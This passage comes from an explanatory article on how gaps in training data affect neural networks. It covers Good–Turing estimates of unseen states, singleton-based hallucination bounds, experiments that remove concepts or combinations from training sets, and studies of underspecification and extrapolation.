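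They also found that, with a still finer description of tilt and movement, about 95 percent of the probability in a separate set of 1,674 windows from an industry partner lay in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was also 95 percent for 275 hospital admissions from the public demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records, when they defined the state as the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. They conclude that such blindness is a general property of deployed machine learning.

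This conclusion is too strong, mainly because the result depends on how finely one defines the states. Arithmetic limits the blind-spot mass that the PAMAP2 descriptions could produce. A state that is blind at τ = 5 has at most four windows, and at least one state must have more than four.

| Description of a state | States observed | Largest possible estimate at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | 14 | 3% |
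| Activity and tilt | 44 | 11% |
| Activity, tilt and intensity | 78 | 20% |

None of these descriptions could come near 95 percent. Reaching it with 1,674 windows takes roughly 400 states or more, or about four windows per state on average. Reaching it with the 275 admissions takes only about 66 different diagnoses. With samples this small, a fine enough description will always make most states look blind, so the agreement between the two data sets is weak evidence of a general law.

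At the extremes, a description that includes the wearer's identity puts every new customer in an unseen state, while a description with only one state has no unseen states. In 113,767 segments of simulated test drives, *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) found 97 percent of the possible scenario classes under one coarse description and 26 percent under the full one, which left 3,702 classes unseen. These percentages count every class equally, however likely it is to occur. The useful level of detail depends on which differences affect the network's performance, and counting examples cannot show which ones do. For example, a network that has learned to ignore a sensor's tilt may perform well at tilts that are rare in its training data.

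Pal and colleagues' calculation of P(x) has a different problem. They present the method as an application of Good–Turing estimation, but they use "plug-in" probabilities, which are each state's share of the sample. A state with no examples then has an estimated probability of zero, so the estimated missing mass is always zero. Leaving one out corrects this by counting only the *other* examples of each observation's state. There are fewer than τ of these if the state has at most τ examples in total, so the better estimate is the share of observations in states with at most τ examples. Suppose the 1,000 traffic scenes include 80 kinds seen once and 30 seen twice. For τ = 2, the plug-in estimate is 8 percent and the corrected one is 14 percent. For the wearable and hospital data at τ = 5, the correction could add only about five points, because the estimate is already near 95 percent.

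The samples are also unlikely to be independent. Successive PAMAP2 windows overlap by half, and all of them come from two people, so states look better supported than they would be for a new wearer. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) applies blind-spot mass to AI agents, counting how often a log contains each state and each state-action pair. It also uses plug-in frequencies, and steps within one agent's run are rarely independent.

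The accuracy formula that Pal and colleagues call a "coverage-imposed ceiling" is an identity that holds for any division of the operating context into two parts, even a random one. It becomes a ceiling only when combined with an upper limit on accuracy in blind states. With 30 percent blind-spot mass, overall accuracy could reach 100 percent without such a limit, but could not exceed 85 percent if accuracy in blind states were at most 50 percent. Testing such a limit is difficult because blind states have few examples by definition. In the industry partner's data, each test used five windows per activity. Even if all five are classified correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from 57 to 100 percent.

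Blind-spot mass is more useful for deciding what data to collect next. Pal and colleagues weight each state by the harm an error would cause. In an illustration with a threshold of τ = 150 windows, forward and backward falls contribute most to the weighted total, while walking contributes nothing because it has 307 windows. This ranking also depends on the chosen states and weights, but developers can inspect and dispute those choices.

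### Facts that a language model has seen once

The most developed use of Good–Turing estimation in machine learning concerns hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Here the kinds are facts, and the theory can connect missing mass to errors because it assumes the facts have no pattern that would let a model infer one from another.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays as their example. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training data contain no errors, though they may contain answers of "I don't know". The *singleton rate* s is the number of questions that receive a proper answer exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99 percent, every learning algorithm produces a model for which

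error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures one form of miscalibration. We find δ by taking the answers to which the model assigns a probability above a certain threshold and comparing how often they occur in the model's output and in the training distribution.

The proof relies on the training data containing no information about the birthday of a person who never appears in them. The date could just as well have been chosen at random after training, so any date the model gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The share of such questions is approximately s, by Good–Turing estimation. To show that the model will actually give dates, Kalai and colleagues turn it into a classifier that accepts an answer as valid if the model assigns it a high enough probability. This classifier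 does no better than a coin toss on unseen birthdays, and the model's error rate must be at least about twice the classifier's.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with birthdays. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of them. The percentages refer to mentions rather than people. Suppose a corpus mentions Einstein's birthday 80 times and the birthdays of 20 other people once each. The birthdays mentioned once make up 20 of the 21 birthdays but only 20 of the 100 mentions, so the singleton rate is 20 percent. The bound assumes that users ask about each birthday as often as the training data mentions it, so a user who asks only about obscure people should expect more errors.

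The correction terms lower the bound more for smaller data sets. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 percent for 100 million training examples and under 8 percent for one million. The bound cannot be much higher in general, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

### Why abstaining escapes the bound

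A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because such a model has a large δ. Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the data better. The resulting model imitates both how often people answer a question and what they answer. Where the text would normally contain a date, the model produces one even if the correct date was not in its training data.

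Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but not lower it. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), proposes that test questions state the penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

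They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and correct answers for all four models, so the safeguard looks harmful on a test that measures only accuracy. Abstaining changes how a model responds where data is missing, but doesn't supply the missing data.

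### Experiments with the share of facts seen once

The 2025 theorem extends one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which did not cover questions or abstentions. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experiments on the earlier theorem. Miao and Kearns trained very simple language models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The smaller rise in hallucination is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration rose too.

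Miao and Kearns also increased miscalibration on purpose. They trained the language model T5-Small on invented biographies, about 28 percent of which appeared once. Near the end of training, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40 percent, while the model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But with two GPT-2 models, repetition near the end increased hallucinations, and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8 to 10 percent.

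Repeating an example adds no new fact. It makes the model more likely to produce statements it has already learned well, so hallucinations can decrease without coverage improving. Repetition also invalidates Good–Turing estimation, since copying every singleton would reduce the estimated missing mass to zero. Removing duplicates, a common step in preparing training text, raises the estimate instead, to 100 percent if every fact appears only once. Developers therefore need to count how often each fact appears before they repeat examples or remove duplicates.

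Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that the argument does not require calibration. They call a model innovative if it assigns any probability to statements absent from its training data. Suppose that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that at most one in 1,000 of them is true. Then, with a probability of at least 95 percent, at least 98 percent of the probability that the model assigns to unseen statements falls on false ones. A larger corpus does not change this as long as the model keeps producing new statements and true ones remain as rare among them.

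The theory assumes that unseen statements are equally likely, which is a weak assumption outside birthdays and similar facts. For example, a model can work out a sum it has never seen, and a chemist can tell a plausible new compound from an absurd one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) replaces this assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that are more plausible than the rest. Discoveries and some hallucinations both come from this frontier. If every statement on it has an even chance of being true, a model should produce one false statement for every discovery. The share of facts seen once then also limits the rate of discovery.

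Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models on sets of chemical formulas, varying the share of singletons from 0 to 100 percent. They then asked the models for materials added to a public database after the training data ended. More singletons led to more correct formulas, and a similar experiment with DNA sequences gave the same result. In a test on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, hallucinations rose along with discoveries. Training the models on the reasoning examples three or five times instead of once increased miscalibration and removed the benefit of singletons.

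The definition of a singleton was again a choice. For materials, Uzunoglu and colleagues counted combinations of chemical elements, so water and hydrogen peroxide count as the same kind. For DNA, a sequence of 200 bases was a singleton if it shared at most 150 bases with any other sequence. They also set the share of singletons themselves instead of sampling from a natural population. Their experiments therefore show how the composition of a training set affects a model, but do not test how accurately the share of singletons estimates the missing mass of a real operating context.

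## Experiments that remove known parts of the training data

When the missing mass is small, a network will rarely meet conditions absent from its training data, but it may still perform badly in them. Researchers can measure how badly by removing a known part of the training data, retraining the network, and testing it on the removed conditions.

### Why removal shows cause

Networks usually do worse on conditions that are rare in their training data, but rarity may not be the cause, because whatever makes a condition rare can also make it difficult. For example, street images of children in rain at night are scarce, and they are also dark and blurred by water on the lens. A detector might miss these children because it was trained on too few examples or because the images are hard to interpret. Comparing its accuracy across conditions in an existing data set cannot separate the two explanations.

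Removing a condition from the training data separates the effect of its absence from the difficulty of the test images. A network trained with the condition and one trained without it are tested on the same images, so a consistent difference between them must come from the training data. Removal also makes the training set smaller, so experimenters can check whether size matters by removing the same number of other examples instead.

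In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) made this check for a network that uses a scan of a person's brain activity to reconstruct the picture they are looking at. Of the 9,000 pictures with scans in one participant's training data, 1,934 showed animals. The researchers trained the network on all the data, then without the animal pictures, and then without 1,934 random pictures of other things. They used an object detector to determine whether the reconstructions of animal pictures contained animals.

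| Training data | Pictures | Right kind of animal | Any animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9,000 | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Without random other pictures | 7,066 | 45.6% | 76.7% |
| Without animal pictures | 7,066 | 1.5% | 5.4% |

Removing a random fifth of the training data made almost no difference, but without animals in the training data, the system lost nearly all ability to reconstruct them. This comparison covers only one participant and one concept. In a wider experiment with four participants and twelve concepts, such as vehicles and food, three reconstruction systems kept 22, 22 and 63 percent of their success on the removed concept. Two of the three, including the best, had also trained on scans of other people looking at examples of that concept.

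A general similarity score fell much less. It measures how often a reconstruction is closer to its own original than another reconstruction is. For one system, MindEye2, it fell from 95.9 to 88.5 percent, while success at reconstructing the removed objects fell from 44.3 to 9.6 percent.

### Robot instructions with missing combinations

The pedestrian detector's training data includes the individual concepts but lacks a combination of them. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied such gaps with a simulated robot arm that learns by imitating demonstrations. Each instruction is to put one of four objects in one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks.

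The researchers varied the number of tasks in the training data, but always included every object, container and button at least once. They also kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, so adding tasks meant fewer demonstrations of each, and any benefit from variety could not come from a larger data set. For example, 1,200 demonstrations provide 300 for each of four tasks, 75 for each of 16, or about 19 for each of 64.

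| Training tasks | Loss on seen tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00648 | 0.03421 | 0.83% |
| 8 | 0.00663 | 0.01548 | 23.93% |
| 16 | 0.00667 | 0.00756 | 82.29% |

The loss on seen tasks barely changed, while success on unseen combinations rose from nearly zero to over 80 percent. A developer who checked only seen tasks would find the three networks equally good, or even slightly prefer the worst one.

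**The three-part bound.** Wang and colleagues analyse the difference between a network's average loss in training and in operation, which they call the generalization gap. They prove that

|loss in operation − loss in training| ≤ M · (marginal shift + compositional shift + context–action shift)

M is the largest possible loss. Each shift is a sum of absolute differences between probabilities in training and in operation, and lies between 0 and 2.

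- The *marginal shift* concerns how often each value of one component occurs, such as each object.
- The *compositional shift* concerns which containers and buttons accompany a given object.
- The *context–action shift* concerns the scenes and correct movements that accompany a given full instruction.

In the proof, the probability of a situation is a product of three corresponding factors. These factors change one at a time from their training values to their operating values, and each change contributes one term.

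The bound identifies possible sources of failure, but it is too loose to explain the results. Suppose all 64 tasks are equally common in operation. If the training data contain four tasks, with one container and one button for each object, the marginal shift is 0 and the compositional shift is 1.875. With 16 tasks that spread the combinations evenly, the compositional shift is still 1.5. The bound therefore permits a difference of at least 1.5M in both cases, although the difference can never exceed M because the loss always lies between 0 and M.

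**Pairwise coverage.** Each task contains three pairs: object and container, object and button, and container and button. The number of these pairs that had appeared in training was a better predictor of success on unseen tasks. For a given number of training tasks, the robot generally succeeded more often when more of the pairs were familiar.

There are 48 such pairs, so 16 tasks can cover each pair exactly once. One way to build such a set is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3, then match each combination of object and container with the button whose number is the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by 4.

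After training on a set of 16 tasks with this property, the robot succeeded on 78.2 percent of attempts at the other 48. (The 82.29 percent above also comes from 16 training tasks, so results vary by a few points.) Training on all 64 tasks gave a success rate of 78.6 percent, but this measures only tasks the robot had trained on. With small and medium budgets, the 16-task set did better than the full set, and the difference shrank as the budget grew.

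The pedestrian detector's data have pairwise coverage too. The robot mostly handled the combinations still missing from its data, but its task is easier in this respect because pressing a button takes much the same movement whichever object the robot has just put down. Rain, darkness and a child's small size all affect the same pixels, and their combined effect may not be predictable from any pair of them. Wang and colleagues also expect that longer robot tasks may need coverage of combinations of more than two components.

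They repeated the pairwise design with human demonstrations, using nine of 27 possible tasks for training. Success was 11.67 percent on the seen tasks and 12.96 percent on the unseen ones. The similar rates fit the claim that pairwise coverage is enough, but they are weak evidence for it because the robot failed about seven times in eight.

**Movements without the right instructions.** In the smallest training set, object 0 always went with container 0 and button 0, object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on. A robot that followed only the object's name would perform all four training tasks perfectly. That rule fits the training data as well as the intended one does, and success on the other 60 tasks was 0.4 percent.

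The researchers then trained this network briefly on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and success on the 60 tasks rose to 54.7 percent. This figure does not measure generalization to missing combinations, because the network had now seen every task. The increase suggests that the network had already learned the movements but had not linked them to the instructions. A network trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse.

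The extra demonstrations reduced success on the four original tasks. When Wang and colleagues gave the same 64 demonstrations to a network already trained on the 16-task pairwise set, its performance declined, possibly because it fitted the few new examples too closely.

In a harder task, the robot must put two objects in different containers. The instruction names both objects but only the second object's container, so the robot has to choose a different container for the first. The right first movement therefore depends on a later part of the instruction.

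Wang and colleagues trained a robot on 12 of 36 possible tasks each time, but varied whether those tasks included 12, 9, 6 or 4 combinations of first object and second container. The objects and containers still varied, but with fewer combinations, the robot succeeded less often on unseen tasks and more often put the first object in the container meant for the second. With only four, it also became much worse at grasping objects, perhaps because the first and second objects had become too closely linked in the data.

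Success on the training tasks rose as the number of combinations fell, because each combination had more demonstrations. A test on those tasks alone would therefore have favoured the data sets that generalized worst.

A common remedy is to divide the instruction into steps and give the network only the part for the current step. This worked well for the independent task with objects, containers and buttons, even with few training tasks. In the dependent task, it removed the information the network needed to choose the first container, and adding training data could not replace that information.

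### When pretrained networks already cover the gap

Image data sets contain many missing combinations too. Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, counted how often each visual concept appears within each class, such as a yellow bill within a species of bird. They examined five data sets, including these three:

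| Data set | Class–concept pairs | Concept in under 5% of the class | Concept never in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 78 | 26.9% | 0% |
| CUB (birds) | 62,400 | 67.2% | 53.9% |
| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 56 | 33.9% | 12.5% |

An empty pair is a gap only if the combination belongs to the operating context. Ahammed and colleagues acknowledge that some of the empty pairs in CUB may combine a species with a feature it never has.

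They then tested how well simple classifiers could recognise concepts from a network's internal representation of an image. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. In networks trained to recognise the concepts, the best-covered quarter of pairs scored higher than the worst-covered quarter by 0.094 for faces, 0.031 for birds and 0.084 for skin lesions.

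To test whether coverage caused such differences, Ahammed and colleagues chose 24 species-feature pairs from the bird data. They reduced the training examples of each pair to 75, 50 and 25 percent, then to one example, and then to none. Each species still appeared with other features, and each feature in other species. The test images did not change.

The reduction had almost no effect. With ordinary concept training, the F1 score fell from 0.675 with all the evidence to 0.665 with none. With the researchers' own method, which shares information between related pairs, it rose from 0.679 to 0.682. None of the five methods' scores changed by more than 0.012, while the 95 percent confidence intervals extended about 0.04 in each direction. These results show no clear degradation, although Ahammed and colleagues write that reducing coverage degrades the representations.

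The differences in the original data may therefore have other causes. A feature that is rare within a species may be harder to see, and F1 scores tend to be lower for rare features even when a classifier is equally good at spotting them. The 24 pairs were unusual because each needed enough examples to make the reduction possible, so the experiment does not rule out an effect for naturally rare pairs.

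Pretraining is another likely reason. The researchers started from DINOv3, a network already trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. They could remove a combination from the labelled bird data but not from that earlier collection, so the final network may still have seen the combination during pretraining.

Kim and colleagues examined the role of pretraining more directly by reversing their task. They trained an encoder to predict a brain scan from a picture, again leaving one concept out of the participant's data. They then converted the predicted scans back into pictures, using a decoder whose training had included the concept. The encoder kept 87 percent of its success on the missing concept, compared with 22 percent for MindEye2. These figures come from only two systems, so they do not show that encoding is always more robust than decoding.

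Both systems contained networks pretrained on ordinary images, at the input end of the encoder and the output end of MindEye2. The encoder's pretrained part already represents a picture of a zebra well, so the encoder only has to connect that representation to brain activity. MindEye2 starts with brain activity and has no examples of the participant's response to zebras. Its pretrained knowledge of what zebras look like can help only after the system has recognised that response.

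Kim and colleagues supported this explanation by using predicted scans as extra training data for decoders. Predictions from an encoder with a pretrained image network helped considerably, while those from an encoder with a random image network hardly helped. In one participant, adding correctly matched scans for pictures of the missing concept closed 64 percent of the gap in recognising objects. Adding the same number of scans for other pictures closed 2 percent, and pairing pictures of the concept with the wrong scans closed 12 percent.

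### Combining operations in language models

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, face a similar problem when they have to apply familiar operations in a new order. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of functions applied to strings of six letters. In one version, each function replaced every letter with another, using a random one-to-one lookup table. The training data included 80 percent of the possible function sequences of a given length, and they tested the models on the rest.

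Models trained only on the final outputs scored 90 to 100 percent across the experiments on new strings with familiar sequences of lookup tables. On new sequences they scored zero, even with only two functions. Models that had also trained on the intermediate results were nearly perfect.

The missing answers can often be deduced from the training data. Suppose the data show the results of "B then A", "C then A" and "B then D". To find the result of "C then D", one applies "C then A", reverses "B then A", and applies "B then D". The effects of A and B cancel out, leaving C followed by D. This assumes only that each name always stands for the same one-to-one table. The models trained on final outputs did not learn a solution that used this structure.

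With other functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only vowels, models trained on final outputs often succeeded on new sequences of them. Pruthi and colleagues found that many of these sequences had the same effect as a sequence in the training data. For example, sorting a string before finding its most frequent letter doesn't change the result. Accuracy was 70 percent when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, but 4 percent when no test sequence had an effect similar to that of a training sequence.

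This separation has to be strict. The researchers treated two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1 percent of inputs. When they raised this threshold to 95 percent, accuracy on the supposedly unrelated sequences was 84 percent, because many partial equivalents remained in the training data. A test of "unseen combinations" can therefore greatly overestimate how well a network combines what it has learned.

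Coverage still mattered for models trained on intermediate results. Pruthi and colleagues gradually changed how often each function appeared in each position, in opposite directions for training and testing. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference grew, including for these models. Changing which functions followed one another affected accuracy on the lookup tables less, unless some pairs were entirely missing from training.

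In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) examined the opposite problem, in which training examples appear to require a combination but do not. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters, to write short programs that transform grids of coloured cells. The model could not solve any of these tasks before training. Every training set contained 450 examples with one operation and 100 with two, but the two-operation examples varied in two ways.

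Some of the programs had a simpler equivalent. For example, two mirror operations can amount to a single rotation. The inputs and outputs shown to the model could also fit a simpler program by chance. If all the grids are symmetrical, for instance, they cannot show whether the program includes a mirror operation. The table shows the share of 500 new two-operation tasks that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

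| Programs in training | Examples chosen to rule out simpler programs | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Need two operations | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Have a simpler equivalent | 0.6% | 0.1% |

(The 18.3 percent excludes one training run that failed. Including it gives 16.4 percent.)

All four data sets have the same number of two-operation examples, so their coverage is equal by that count. Only the examples that required both operations taught the model to combine them. With 250 such examples, it solved 33.6 percent of two-operation tasks but only 2.2 percent of three-operation tasks. A model trained only on single operations still solved at most 1 percent of two-operation tasks after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

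### Concept frequency in web-scale data

Researchers rarely retrain the largest models with one concept removed, so much of the evidence about them is correlational. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions from the web. These studies found a log-linear relationship between a class's frequency in the training data and CLIP's accuracy on it, meaning that each tenfold increase in frequency goes with roughly the same gain in accuracy.

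Other differences between common and rare concepts could explain part of this relationship. A rare class may be one of many similar species, while a common class such as "dog" is easier to tell apart. Captions probably name familiar things more reliably than obscure ones. Common concepts also appear in more varied settings and alongside more related concepts, and test images of them may be near-copies of training images. A correlation cannot show how much accuracy would change if developers added examples of a rare concept and changed nothing else.

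Liang and colleagues came closer to an experiment by changing the frequencies. They grouped training images into clusters of similar pictures and sampled from each cluster in proportion to

(number of images in the cluster)^α

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary random sampling, and setting α = 0 makes every cluster contribute equally. With α = 0.2, a cluster 1,000 times as large as another contributes only about four times as many samples. Each model trained on 106 million samples, including repeats. The researchers tested accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1,000 classes, and on *Let It Wag!*, a collection of 290 rare classes.

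| α | ImageNet | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| 1.0 | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.0 | 38.5% | 19.5% |

In a larger experiment with 640 million samples, the method raised accuracy on the rare classes from 36.2 to 46.5 percent. The composition of the training data therefore affects accuracy, apart from how hard the classes are. But the method changes thousands of clusters at once, and it reduces redundancy among common images while repeating rare ones. The experiment does not show how much accuracy depends on the frequency of any single concept, or what happens when a concept is absent.

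Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, held the size of the training set fixed and chose images to strengthen poorly represented concepts. When they selected 10 percent of a data set of North American birds this way, accuracy was 42.9 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for a random 10 percent. In another data set, where most birds appear against a typical background, their selection raised accuracy on the group of images with the worst results from 52.3 to 68.6 percent.

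Zhang and colleagues report that favouring rare concepts too strongly can reduce accuracy when a task depends on features that recur in many images. Their method did not outperform the alternatives in every comparison. Training on all the North American bird images gave 80.3 percent accuracy, so better coverage did not make up for losing nine-tenths of the data.

### Which gaps networks bridge

The robot handled most missing combinations, while the small transformers trained on final outputs failed on all new sequences of lookup tables. One likely reason is that the robot's camera shows the result after it puts down the object, so the next movement depends mainly on the button's name. Its task therefore resembles that of the transformers trained on intermediate results, which also succeeded. The transformers trained on final outputs had to combine the functions internally, with no example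 of the result after each step.

A network is thus most likely to cope with a combination missing from its training data if it can handle the parts separately and the data rule out shortcuts that ignore some of them. It is much less likely to cope when the parts interact in a way that never appears in the data, as in the task with two containers. The pedestrian detector has to recognise a child in rain at night from a single image, with no intermediate step. Pretraining on a wide range of images might still make up for the missing combination, as it may have done for the birds.

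When a whole concept is missing from the training data, varying the remaining data does not make up for it. The brain-decoding systems improved when given examples of the concept, even artificial ones. The encoder still worked without them because its image network already represented the concept.

Some of these findings hold for larger models. Pruthi and colleagues observed the effect of equivalent sequences in Gemma 3 1B, a language model of about a billion parameters. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of real computer programs. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy substantially on tasks for which the training data included other programs, but only slightly on tasks with no such programs. Ma and Anand repeated their main experiment with models of 4 and 32 billion parameters, which solved 17.0 and 25.4 percent of the two-operation tasks. The larger model still needed examples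 that truly required both operations.

The effects are smaller in ordinary language. Ma and Anand trained Qwen3-8B on questions that require information from two passages, and it reached an F1 score of 0.791 on new questions of this kind. Training on questions that only appeared to need two passages gave 0.752. The model had already learned many relevant facts before this experiment, and the researchers could only roughly determine which questions needed both passages.

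It is also hard to show that a large pretrained model has a gap in its training data. Removing a combination from the fine-tuning data leaves any examples in the pretraining data, and outsiders seldom know what that data contains. A model that succeeds on a supposedly missing combination may therefore have generalized, or it may have been trained on examples that nobody counted. The small experiments can distinguish these explanations because their designers control all the relevant data, but the percentages they report apply only to their own tasks. The experiments give reasons to test a large model on particular combinations, especially those whose parts interact, but they provide no estimate of how often it will fail.

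## How networks behave where they have no data

Removing a condition from the training data can barely affect a network's performance or ruin it. People often call this behaviour unpredictable, a word that covers three different problems. Suppose the pedestrian team trains its detector ten times from different random initial weights, then shows each version a child in rain at night.

- The detectors can be *wrong*. If all ten miss the child, the failure is at least repeatable, and a single test image would reveal it.
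- They can *differ between training runs*. If six find the child and four miss it, testing one version tells the team little about the next.
- They can be *wrong with high confidence*. A detector that outputs "no pedestrian" with 99 percent confidence gives the car no reason to slow down, whereas 55 percent might.

Any of these can occur without the others, except that a confident error is also an error. For example, ten detectors can agree on a wrong answer, or disagree while all giving low confidence.

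### How training on one input changes the output at another

Training corrects a network's outputs only at the training inputs, but the same weights also produce its outputs everywhere else. Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Local Support Learning*, work out the effect for a single linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give the output v = Wx. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to v, and α the size of the training step. One step on x changes the weights by

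ΔW = −α g xᵀ

The output at any other input z therefore changes by

ΔW z = −α g (x · z)

where x · z is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

For example, a layer with one output v and two weights that start at zero is trained on the input x = (1, 2) with the target 1. With the loss ½(v − 1)², the derivative g of the loss with respect to v is −1 at the start. A gradient step with α = 0.1 changes the weights to (0.1, 0.2), and the output at x rises from 0 to 0.5. At z = (2, 1), where x · z = 4, the output rises to 0.4, although z has no label. At (2, −1), the dot product with x is zero and the output stays at 0. Whether the change at z is an improvement depends on whether z should have a similar output to x, which the training step does not take into account.

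The case of a zero dot product also explains how training runs can diverge. Suppose inputs have a third entry that is zero in every training example. No step changes the third weight, so it keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.5 in one run and −0.5 in another, the two networks can agree on all the training data and still differ by 3 at the input (1, 2, 3). (Many developers add a penalty that shrinks unused weights towards zero, which reduces this effect.)

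In a deep network, the calculation applies to each layer separately, with x and z as the inputs to that layer. Two photographs with very different pixels can have similar internal representations, in which case training on one strongly affects the network's output for the other.

Ben-Kish and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a small classifier. After it learned four classes perfectly, training it on two new ones badly distorted the boundaries between the original four. To limit how far an update spreads, they add a gate that applies the new weights only to inputs resembling the new training data. In tests, language models with the gate kept 96.6 percent of their earlier performance after further training, compared with 76.6 percent without it.

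### Networks that agree on their data and diverge elsewhere

In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small networks to output 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. The networks differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. All were accurate at the two training inputs, but each behaved differently between 0 and 1.

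The paper's main argument is that networks trained on enough data approximate the correct probability of each output given the input. The training distribution defines no such probability for inputs outside its support, so there the networks have nothing to approximate. When Müller and colleagues added slight random noise to the training inputs, the networks became much more alike between 0 and 1, even though the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and would have moved only about one example in 3.5 million past the midpoint.

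In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same problem in realistic systems. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5 percent with the second. The forecast depends on where the fitting procedure starts.

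D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They tested both groups on strongly corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

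| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably indicate which copies would be most accurate on pixelated ones. But average accuracy fell by 56 percentage points, far more than the copies differed from one another, so most of the drop was common to all of them.

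Networks with similar average accuracy can also disagree about individual images. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies hardly varied on ObjectNet, yet two copies gave different answers for 51 percent of the images, compared with 25 percent for ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes.

Versions of the same network can also differ in how well their confidence is calibrated on unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Two of the versions had similar calibration on the familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but overall the versions varied more on them than sampling error would easily explain.

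Comparing several training runs can expose this kind of divergence, but not an error that every run shares. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, their networks' outputs often moved towards a single constant. This constant was close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input, which is the fixed output with the lowest average loss on the training data. For an ordinary classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

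The experiments covered eight data sets of images and text, several network designs and three loss functions. The more easily a separate classifier could tell a test set from the training data, the closer the main network's outputs generally were to the constant.

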